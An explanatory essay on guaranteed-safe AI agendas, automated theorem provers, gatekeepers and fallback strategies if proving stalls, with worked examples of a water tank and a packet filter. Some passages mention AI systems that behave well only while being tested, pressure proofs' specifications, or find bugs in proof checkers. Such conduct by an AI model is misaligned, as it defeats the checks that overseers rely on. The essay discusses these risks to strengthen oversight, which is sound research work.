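# Fallback strategies for guaranteed-safe AI if automated proving stalls or arrives late

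## What guaranteed-safe AI promises and why it needs automated provers

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of research agendas for giving dangerous AI systems, or their individual outputs, mathematical guarantees that other people can check. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, several of whom already had their own agendas.

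Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. Tests can show that a system behaves dangerously, but finding no dangerous behaviour is only weak evidence that it is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Bridges were once unreliable too. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of dangerous AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

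Guarantees this strong usually require proofs, and humans write formal proofs very slowly. Most of these researchers therefore count on automated provers, AI systems that search for formal proofs. How much of the programme could continue without such provers depends on what each agenda uses proofs for.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In a small example, a program opens or shuts a water tank's inlet valve once a minute, and the tank overflows when the water rises above 100 centimetres.

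The world model is a mathematical description of how the program's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. For the tank, it needs only two rules: the level rises by 0 to 3 centimetres in a minute when the valve is open, and it never rises when the valve is shut. The model assigns no probabilities within that range because nobody has measured the pipe well enough to supply them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle this kind of uncertainty, known as Knightian, as well as Bayesian uncertainty, which is expressed as probabilities.

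The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Here it is one line: the level never passes 100 centimetres.

The verifier provides a guarantee of stated strength that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Suppose the program opens the valve only when the water level is at 95 or below. A minute's inflow can then raise the level to 98 at most. Above 95, the valve stays shut and the water can't rise, so a tank that starts below 100 stays below 100 for as long as the program runs. If the program is a neural network, someone must also prove that it keeps the valve shut above 95 for every reading the sensor can produce, which is much harder than proving the argument about the tank.

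The guarantee covers only what the model describes, so it does not cover a valve that sticks open if the model omits that failure. Dalrymple and colleagues bound the effect of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a real-world confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million per minute, the tank is safe for a day with probability at least 99.86%, but over a year that lower bound falls to 59%. The proof is equally valid in both cases, and a better prover would not change either figure.

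The paper's formal definition generalises this. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, which is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible set. The definition requires the world model to cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification, but it does not require a formal proof.

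That coverage requirement is easy to meet for a tank. The paper's own examples vary widely in how much the world model must cover. For translating C programs into Rust, it is little more than a list of permitted inputs and attacker abilities, but for screening orders for synthetic DNA, it has to capture the relationship between molecular structure and disease.

### Why finding a proof is hard and checking it is cheap

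A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes finding a proof as a search through all possible strings, whose number grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking a finished proof takes one pass from top to bottom. The paper cites a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* makes the same comparison, saying it is much easier to verify that something is a needle than to find it in the haystack.

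Good provers break the goal into smaller goals instead of trying every string. With two choices per symbol, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40. If a lemma splits the proof into two halves of length 20, there are only about 2.1 million candidates to try. Much of a mathematician's skill lies in choosing the right lemma, and Tegmark and Omohundro hoped language models would learn to do this.

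This asymmetry lets people use a prover they don't trust. The prover may be an inscrutable network, or even a hostile one, because a false proof fails the check. The proof checker is small enough for humans to read in full. In an early sketch of this idea, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, put the condition precisely: the AI's heuristics may affect the checker's computational cost but not its correctness. (Davidad is the name under which David Dalrymple writes.)

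A sound checker can't correct a theorem that states the wrong property, though. One commenter on that post remarked that an AI able to find such a policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, so it can exploit any gap between the formal statement and what people meant. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann argues that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, which humans have to audit carefully.

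Guaranteed-safe AI needs automated proof search because writing proofs by hand takes so much work. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, an operating-system kernel that people built and proved correct "with gargantuan effort". Their plan calls for verified software soon across data centres, laboratories, weapons and power grids.

Dalrymple and colleagues outline how one might train a prover for guaranteed-safe AI, following a 2020 proposal by Christian Szegedy. Language models translate the existing mathematical literature into formal statements. A prover attempts those statements, and whatever passes the checker becomes training data for both the translator and the prover. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this fairly safe, since an AI that interacts only with a proof checker learns little about the outside world. They hope to reach near-expert proving with systems below "ASL-4", the band in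 Anthropic's risk classification that starts at roughly human-level intelligence, so their plan depends on good provers arriving before dangerous general AI.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

A gatekeeper is a mechanism that lets an AI's output take effect only if an accompanying proof checks. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, worked the idea out for a British research programme, with the balancing of an electricity grid among the possible applications. Applied to the grid, the workflow goes like this:

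1. Experts state the problem. With help from AI models adapted to the task, they write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen. Humans review every change. A specification could require, for instance, a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have come to no harm had it done nothing.
2. AI produces a solution and a proof. A training loop yields a neural network that controls the grid and that is comparatively easy to verify. A prover then looks for a certificate that, from every starting condition the model allows, the chance of an unsafe course of events stays under the limit. When the verifier finds a counterexample instead, it goes back into training.
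3. A proof checker, itself formally verified, goes through the certificate and accepts or rejects it.
4. The operators release the controller if the certificate passes and the people responsible judge that the benefits exceed the risks.

The gate can also apply to individual actions. Tegmark and Omohundro want even inscrutable AI systems to supply a safety proof for each action they recommend, and DNA synthesisers to run only when given one. This requires many more proofs, each with a deadline. Dalrymple describes a design that tolerates missed deadlines. Before each action, a fast verifier must certify that a simple, trusted backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, since the previous step's certificate already established that it can reach a safe state from there.

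Without a working prover, a gatekeeper lets nothing through. Davidad considered this a virtue of the plan, because if one of its hypotheses turned out false, people would notice before deployment and have "a flop rather than a catastrophe." That is right about the system behind the gatekeeper, but blocking that system doesn't make the AI systems that other people run without a gatekeeper any safer, and those people have no reason to install one that lets nothing through.

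### Four agendas and how much each leans on provers

Tegmark and Omohundro promise the most and depend most on automated provers. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its requirements, running on hardware that can run nothing else. Neural networks would help discover algorithms and proofs, but the deployed program would generally be ordinary code. In a small example from Tegmark's talk, a network learned to add binary numbers, an automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that it adds all numbers correctly, though addition has an unusually clear specification. Their case for calling this the only path to controllable AI rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many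 states, so if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a clever enough adversary may find it. The argument puts no limit on how long the proof might be, so the whole plan depends on how capable the prover is. In 2023 they conceded that strong enough provers for code did not yet exist. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected theorem proving at PhD level in about two years, and advised preparing for those tools over building much with the current ones. In mathematics, at least, provers had reached that level by 2026.

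Dalrymple's agenda began as the Open Agency Architecture, which separates learning a world model from planning against it and from acting in real time. The plan rests on several explicit hypotheses, including that AI-assisted model checking, an automated way of verifying a system against a formal model, becomes feasible "soon enough" for a sufficiently large coalition to prefer this route. The sketch grew into Safeguarded AI, a programme the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed with £59 million. It promised a working gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain and, in the longer run, a path that rival AI powers could agree to follow. In Dalrymple's game-theoretic model, such an agreement holds only if the route takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. The programme depends heavily on provers and devotes a whole research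 area to proof search, though it accepts many kinds of certificate besides classical proofs. In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected general AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025).

Yoshua Bengio's approach hardly needs an automated prover. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes computing an upper limit on the probability that each action an AI suggests will cause harm, and blocking the action if the limit is too high. The method considers rival theories of the world, one of which is assumed to be correct, though nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm under any of these theories therefore can't underestimate the danger, and weighting the theories by how well they fit the data keeps the method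 from blocking everything. Humans proved the underlying theorems once, on paper. At run time, the method depends on a neural network that estimates how plausible each theory is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a plan for a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and which could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. The latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), contains a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under stated assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. The proof defines danger relative to the best beliefs the data support, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. One key stage, which sorts the training text into facts and mere claims,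 exists only as a list of requirements.

Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out their programme of verified AI in 2022. Dalrymple and colleagues describe it as a set of principles for extending formal methods, the established techniques for proving software and hardware correct, to systems that contain learned parts. For a self-driving car, people can formally specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally specify what it means to recognise one. Seshia and colleagues therefore specify safety for the whole system, replace the neural network with a simpler abstraction that tools can analyse, and split the overall proof into smaller obligations for the components. They also connect the proofs made at design time with checks while the system runs. Better provers would extend the reach of this approach, but it suits the tools that engineers already have. Its goal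 is correspondingly more modest, to produce AI-based systems that meet particular specifications rather than to control superintelligence.

### How strong a guarantee has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the assurance they give.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that results are comparable across systems |
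| 3 | Tests from templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool chooses new inputs in the light of the system's responses |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | The same coverage, with a white-box search that starts where trouble seems likeliest |
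| 8 | As level 7, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a formal proof that it is zero |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

They count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. The step from 7 to 8 matters because a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite computing time gives an operator no assurance after any finite amount of computation. Level 9 centers on a sound bound, an upper limit on the probability of failure that is never below the true value if the stated assumptions hold. Level 10 is optional where a formal proof exists, since humans can read the proof checker instead of the proof.

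The scale grades the kind of assurance, not the size of the risk. A sound bound of 30% on the risk is at level 9, though no reasonable regulator would approve an aircraft on that basis. The grade also holds only relative to the world model. The paper grades world models and specifications on separate scales, and a level 9 proof about a black-box simulator, which is near the bottom of the world-model scale, is only about as reliable as the simulator.

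Tegmark and Omohundro aim for level 9, as does the Safeguarded AI workflow. Bengio's limit on harm would belong there too if a computer could calculate it exactly, but a neural network's estimate belongs at a lower level because it is guaranteed to be correct only with unlimited computation.

The founding paper on guaranteed-safe AI is less absolute than its title suggests and already contains most of the fallbacks. Its definition admits asymptotic guarantees, so a system could qualify with a verifier at level 6 or 7, below what the paper calls strong. It says that where nobody can find a proof certificate, an estimated limit on the probability of harm may have to suffice. Because nobody knows when AI will cross each threshold of danger, it also calls for an "anytime" portfolio of research, from evaluations that take few resources to full proofs, so that society has the best available protection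 at every moment. It counts partial successes such as secure software, chips that work only in permitted places, remote kill switches and verified sensors, which may all be feasible even if the most ambitious proposals are not. For deployed systems, it recommends monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. It also suggests verifying a system for a limited period at a time, so that each proof has less to cover.

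### Stalled provers, late provers and the fallbacks

Automated proving stalls if provers never become able to do the proofs that guaranteed-safe AI needs. This could happen even if provers improve quickly at mathematics, because these proofs are about messier objects than those in mathematics. Ammann grants that it may be intractable to prove in closed form that a neural network keeps a power grid stable.

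A prover that arrives late can do the proofs, but only after dangerous AI is already in use. Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated this problem for one of their own routes, in which an AI turns all its black-box knowledge into verifiable code. This may require human-level general intelligence, and some researchers think it will be too late by the time AI reaches that level.

If automated proving stalls, the fallback is permanent and has to be good enough by itself. If automated provers arrive late, the fallback has to work for some years, and it helps a great deal if people can later swap in proofs without rebuilding everything.

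Even if a perfect prover arrived tomorrow, other obstacles would remain, such as a world model that leaves out a sticking valve. One early critic of the agenda, who had declined to co-author the guaranteed-safe AI paper, argued in a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post that the fatal problems lie in defining the world model and the specification.

The options for a world without adequate provers are these:

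- Engineers can prove only the critical components, such as a kernel, a firewall or a kill switch, and leave the rest of the system unproved.
- They can train a learned certificate, a function whose checked properties imply that a system is safe, alongside a neural network small enough for the check to be feasible.
- Evaluators can infer a statistical bound from sampled trials, a limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence.
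- Researchers can compute a probability bound from a model of the world, as Bengio and colleagues propose.
- Operators can surround an unproved system with runtime monitors that detect violations, shields that block any action from which safety could no longer be kept, and backup controllers that take over.
- Funders and researchers can drop the agenda and spend the money and talent on other kinds of AI safety work.

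## Keeping full proof as the goal

The case against having a fallback starts with the risk that a clever adversary could defeat it. Any assurance short of proof is a belief backed by evidence, and Tegmark and Omohundro argue that adversaries can easily manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. An AI that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If a monitor catches 99% of attacks, an attacker with enough attempts will get past it. A proof holds up against such adversaries because even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore hold that anyone who proposes another way to control superintelligence should explain in detail how it guarantees success. They would also spend a great deal on provable safety. They ask what human survival is worth when the world economy produces $105 trillion a year, and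 $50 trillion is among the figures they mention.

The rest of the case for full proof is about timing. If provers will soon be good enough, second-best methods take researchers away from the real solution and will be obsolete by the time they work. In 2023, the belief that provers soon would be good enough was mostly hope. The best neural prover that Tegmark and Omohundro could cite proved 82.6% of the theorems in the MetaMath library, and they compared automated proving to the fields that machine learning was about to transform in 2014.

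Both claims have to be true for the conclusion to follow, so a lot depends on how far provers have actually come.

### Proving theorems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program, the kernel, can check. A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

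Checking the proof was fast, as the theory predicts. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Another checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on the same 61.6-gigabyte file, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). This speed helps a gatekeeper, which may have to check proofs under time pressure.

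The Riemann proof followed several other large results. In early September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely autonomously. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, though Claude had a human proof from 1995 to follow. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45% of which included some Lean code. A sign error has already invalidated three of the papers without Lean code.

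In the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how far to trust such results. For about 38 of the OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard wants someone to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one and that the code compiles before anyone calls a theorem proved. Compiling can also be difficult. He ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

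The security argument also got its first serious test in mathematics. A stronger adversary that can't prove a false theorem might attack the proof checker instead, and in 2026 AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs in checkers, including Lean's kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a remedy that relies on more proof, a checker called con-leche that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. Everything con-leche accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the checker. The compiler could still contain a bug, so Lean's developers translated con-leche into Rust and recommend running both versions.

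Breitner (2026), who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to. So the bugs were real, but such an unprompted attack remains hypothetical. Tegmark and Omohundro's claim holds up well here, though "cheap to check" now involves several checkers and a good deal of expert maintenance.

### Proving programs

Guaranteed-safe AI needs proofs about software far more than proofs in number theory. In what Tegmark calls "vericoding", a human writes a formal specification, and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, he reported vericoding success rates of 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate on the easier task of proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

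The spread between languages exists because Dafny passes routine reasoning to an automatic solver, so the AI only has to supply hints, while Lean requires it to supply the whole argument.

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark from February, removes one weakness of such comparisons by setting the same 77 classical algorithms in every language. The best success rates were 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 7.8% in Lean. These are about half of Tegmark's figures for Dafny and Rust, and under a third of the figure for Lean. Because the tasks differ, the gap shows how much a success rate depends on the choice of problems and is not evidence of a decline. Gemini 3 roughly tripled its Dafny score when it could revise its work after an error message, while the open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are best read as a starting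 point for 2026.

Two benchmark efforts from May 2026 make the tasks harder or more realistic. *VeriContest* (2026) draws on competitive programming. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing repository, which is much closer to an engineer's daily work than writing a new algorithm. All these scores need some checking, because Dafny has annotations that switch verification off or turn a claim into an axiom. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) deals with AI-written code that passes the verifier but proves little.

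Benchmarks consist of small programs. The largest test on real software came in October, when Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the company Theorem. The two companies began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

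In a few weeks this produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the proof for a binary of 18,000 machine instructions takes around 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

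The older standard of comparison is seL4, an operating-system kernel that people proved correct by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is about two lines of C per working day. Claude worked much faster, but what it proved is much weaker. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a library that did nothing would pass most tests for not crashing. The 180 million lines are also the total for many separate proofs about medium-sized programs, not the size of a single verified system.

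Some projects had a narrower scope but went into more depth. In the same work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish as it runs a program compiled for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. Leip's team combined frontier models with expert human guidance, much as Breitner did with con-leche.

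The largest gains so far have come where one specification serves many targets. "It never crashes" applies to every library, and "the translation means the same as the original" applies to every translation. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* used the second specification to translate proofs from Rocq to Lean, reportedly 350 times faster than manual verification. A person writes the generator of specifications once, so human effort stays constant as the amount of verified code grows. But a gatekeeper for a power grid or a DNA synthesiser needs its own specification, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, already see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck.

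### What makes a system harder than a theorem

Suppose an engineer replaces the valve on the water tank from the earlier example with a cheaper one that responds a minute late. The program still orders the valve shut above 95 centimetres, and up to 3 centimetres still flow in each minute. The level can now go from 95 to 98 to 101, so the tank can overflow and the old proof no longer applies.

Lowering the threshold to 92 makes the tank safe again if it starts at 95 or below. The obvious proof still fails, because it would have to show that if the level is at most 100 now, it will be at most 100 a minute later, and a tank at 100 with its valve still open would go over. The tank never reaches that state, but the proof has to show this. The proof works with a stronger claim, that the level is never above 98 and is at most 95 whenever the valve is open. If this holds at one minute, it also holds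 at the next.

Such a claim is an invariant. Finding the right invariants is the creative part of proving a program, and a real system needs many of them, all mutually compatible. Mathematicians do similar work when they choose lemmas, but they can pick ones that suit an elegant theory, while a program's invariants have to fit whatever code the programmers wrote.

Concurrency makes proofs much harder. Two threads of 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. A proof can cover all of these without checking each one, but it needs invariants that stay true whatever step another thread takes at any moment. The OSS-Fuzz proofs avoid this problem because their model allows only one thread per program. Operating systems, databases and grid controllers run many threads at once, and these are the systems that proponents of guaranteed-safe AI most want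 to protect.

Engineers also change software all the time, unlike the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and one edit can invalidate invariants far away from it. In the small example of the late valve, a change in a part outside the program forced a new threshold, a new invariant and a new proof. If a large system's proofs take a month to repair and its code changes every week, the deployed version is never the verified one. Cheap automated provers could help even if they aren't very capable, because a lot of proof repair is tedious rather than deep.

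Proof size is another obstacle. According to June slides from Lean (2026), a standard technique that turns code and its specification into a list of logical claims to prove "has not scaled so far" inside proof assistants. Anthropic's Rocq proofs made considerable progress four months later, but proof volume remains a concern. At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code, the Linux kernel, with roughly 40 million lines, would need over 900 million lines of proof. De Moura warned in October that the existing way of running external checkers doesn't scale to developments of tens of millions of lines, and that checkers need to work incrementally. The quick check of the Riemann proof a month later suggests that checkers can handle larger proofs than it seemed. Still, a system that changes daily needs checking daily. For the near term, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*,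 on the blog astrangeattractor, treats widely used code bases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk bets.

Finally, a verified program still depends on the software and hardware that run it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code underneath the program, which the proof didn't cover. Proofs about compiled binaries, such as Leip's, narrow this gap by removing the need to trust the compiler. They still assume that the processor matches the model of its instruction set, but real chips overheat, leak information through timing and sometimes flip a bit. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable hardware among their open challenges and call for a bound on the error from treating a physical device as a computation. A prover can use such a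 bound, but the bound has to come from physics and measurement.

### Why large neural networks are a separate problem

Provers that verify ordinary code have trouble verifying a neural network directly, even though it is also a program, because training produces billions of numbers but no argument for why they work. Good programmers always have such an argument for their code, as Tegmark and Omohundro observe, and they split large programs into parts that each have an argument of their own. A prover can reconstruct this reasoning one part at a time.

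Checking every case doesn't make up for the missing structure. In a common type of network, each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, and the network follows a different formula for each combination of active and inactive units. With 300 units there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools rule out most of them in bulk, which works for small control networks but is far from working for a large language model.

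A faster prover wouldn't be enough to guarantee that a language model is safe, because there is often no theorem to prove. Nobody has formally stated "never helps anyone to build a weapon" in terms of the words a model reads and writes. Where a formal statement does exist, it may well be false. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a result that any alignment process which weakens an undesired behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. Given a precise safety claim about such a model, a perfect prover would return a counterexample, which would be useful but wouldn't guarantee safety.

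Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying verified code extracted from neural networks instead of the networks themselves. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He compared this to how cats can't code, while people can write down part of what they know. If he is wrong, this agenda could fail even if provers keep getting better.

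Gatekeeper designs avoid the problem differently, by verifying the network's output rather than the network. If a huge model designs a grid controller, the proof is about the controller, so it holds whether the model understood the problem, guessed or meant harm. Dalrymple's grid controller is itself a network, but one trained to be easy to verify. However, a gatekeeper suits only outputs whose effects somebody can model, such as programs, control signals and DNA sequences. It is of little use for conversation, political strategy or investment advice, and much of what people use AI for is of this kind.

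### How the forecasts did

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would reach PhD-level proving within about two years. The forecast was too cautious for mathematics, because in about that time AI proved a conjecture that the best human mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years.

Software verification has moved in the same direction, though it started further behind. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was new, an engineer at the research firm Galois found that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human "project manager" (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). By autumn 2026 Claude was producing proofs for hundreds of targets, though experts still steered the most intricate jobs, con-leche and the x86 process. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream by changing its economics. Within a year, costs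 have moved in the direction he expected, but it will take longer to see whether ordinary companies adopt formal verification.

ARIA's decision to rely on general AI progress for provers looks sound on this record. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that fairly safe systems would provide near-expert provers before dangerous general AI, and that hope has fared worse. The provers that arrived are general-purpose models, which can attack code as well as verify it. According to Anthropic, AI can now easily find and exploit the many bugs in most software.

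### What a stall would look like now

Automated provers could continue to settle famous conjectures and still be unable to update the proof of an operating system as its code changes. The useful signs of a stall therefore come from software proofs, including how the effort they require changes as systems grow.

| Sign | Latest evidence | What would point to a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per verified line | seL4: 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. OSS-Fuzz: a few weeks for 239 entry points, but a weaker property | Costs keep falling for crash-freedom and level off for full correctness |
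| Repair cost after a change | Dalek Bench tests repair inside a repository, but there is no agreed industrial measure | Mending proofs after a routine update costs about as much as starting again |
| Largest single system | Single-threaded programs, with 18,000 instructions in a typical case | Several generations of models pass without a verified concurrent system of 100,000 lines |
| Lines of proof per unit of code | About 23 per line of C for seL4 and 33 per machine instruction for OSS-Fuzz | The ratio climbs as programs get larger |
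| Unproved targets | Anthropic published specifications for the programs Claude couldn't handle | Newer models fail on the same programs |

The thresholds are matters of judgement, and 100,000 lines is a round number within the range that looks like a reasonable bet today. The list of unproved targets may be the most informative sign because it is hard to game. The specifications are fixed and public, so anyone can run the next model on them and count how many it proves. Repair cost matters most for deployment and is the figure people know least about.

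Evidence from late 2026 suggests that automated proving hasn't stalled. Costs have dropped steeply, and no published result shows them levelling off. Lateness is a greater concern, because attackers can already use AI against any software and need only one flaw in what hasn't been verified. The largest verification effort so far covers 239 entry points on a simulated machine. Dalrymple himself now thinks the agenda is too late. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan doesn't require securing everything at once, however. It would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

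## Proving only critical components

Tegmark and Omohundro would secure the most dangerous places first and then everything else. A more modest plan stops after the first step. Engineers build verified components at the few points on which most of the potential damage depends, and leave everything else, including the AI, unproved. A verified component is a bounded piece of software or hardware with a proof that it meets its own specification.

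The argument for this plan is that some code matters much more to security than the rest. A power company may run tens of millions of lines, but an attacker on the internet has to come in through a small part of them, such as the firewall or the remote login. A bug in the remote login can give that attacker access to the control room's systems, which is far worse than a bug in the payroll software. Proving 10,000 lines of this exposed code correct can therefore improve security more than proving a million lines elsewhere. People proved programs of that size by hand before AI could help, so the plan would remain feasible even if automated provers never improved again. It also doesn't require a formal definition of safe AI, because the specification only has to cover components such as the firewall.

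But proving only critical components leaves many safety questions open. For example, a verified firewall is not evidence that the AI behind it is honest or that the AI's users mean well.

### How to prove a packet filter

Suppose a water company puts a filter on the cable between its pumping station and the internet. The operators write a list of permitted pairs (a, b), where a is a machine inside the station and b is a machine outside. The filter also keeps a table of open connections.

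The specification is that a packet from b reaches a only if (a, b) is on the permitted list at that moment and a started the conversation. The code follows four rules:

- When a sends a packet to b, the filter looks for the pair on the permitted list. If it is there, the filter adds it to the table and forwards the packet. Otherwise it drops the packet.
- When a packet from b arrives for a, the filter forwards it if the pair is in the table and drops it otherwise.
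- When either machine ends the conversation, the filter removes the pair from the table.
- When the operators withdraw a permission, the filter removes the pair from the permitted list.

The invariant is that every pair in the table is on the permitted list and was added because the inside machine sent the first packet. The table starts empty, so the invariant holds at the start. Sending a packet adds only permitted pairs, receiving one changes neither the table nor the permitted list, and ending a conversation only removes pairs from the table.

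Withdrawing a permission breaks the invariant. If the operators withdraw b's permission during a conversation, the pair stays in the table and b's packets keep coming in. The proof fails at this rule because the filter has a real bug, which means a contractor whose access ended yesterday could still be connected today. Testers could easily miss the bug because it appears only when someone withdraws a permission while a conversation is open. Deleting the pair from both lists in a single step fixes it. The invariant then holds under all four rules, and the specification follows for packet sequences of any length.

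That proves the rules, but the engineers still have to show that the compiled program follows them, that the table doesn't overflow when too many conversations open, and that no malformed packet can corrupt memory. These proofs are long and tedious, and automated provers have become good at them.

The proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything it takes for granted. The processor has to work as its manual describes, the proof checker has to be sound, and the permitted list has to match what the operators intended. There must also be no second connection, such as a forgotten modem, which a prover would not detect. Finally, the sender's address on each packet has to be genuine, which is a poor assumption on the internet because anyone can forge it. Engineers can remove this last assumption by adding cryptographic authentication, but that requires more code and another proof.

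### What people achieved by hand

The few hand-made proofs took a lot of work. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals gives a figure of about 27 person-years for the seL4 kernel. Other accounts give 20, probably because they define the project's scope differently. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested such components in the field. Its HACMS programme put seL4 and other verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and then hired professionals to attack them. According to Ammann, the verified components withstood sustained attack. In the helicopter test, the attackers started with control of one compartment of the onboard computer but couldn't reach the flight controls.

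The helicopter also shows that proving a small component can protect a large system. The kernel keeps programs apart, so a proof about its few thousand lines of code limits the damage from the much larger amount of unproved code running on top of it. The attackers could do what they liked inside their compartment without endangering the rest of the helicopter.

A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, and the weakness of such evidence is what led people to guaranteed-safe AI. The HACMS attackers were also human, and AI models now look for bugs much faster. But the attack tested whether the specification and the assumptions had left out an important way to break in, which the proof couldn't test.

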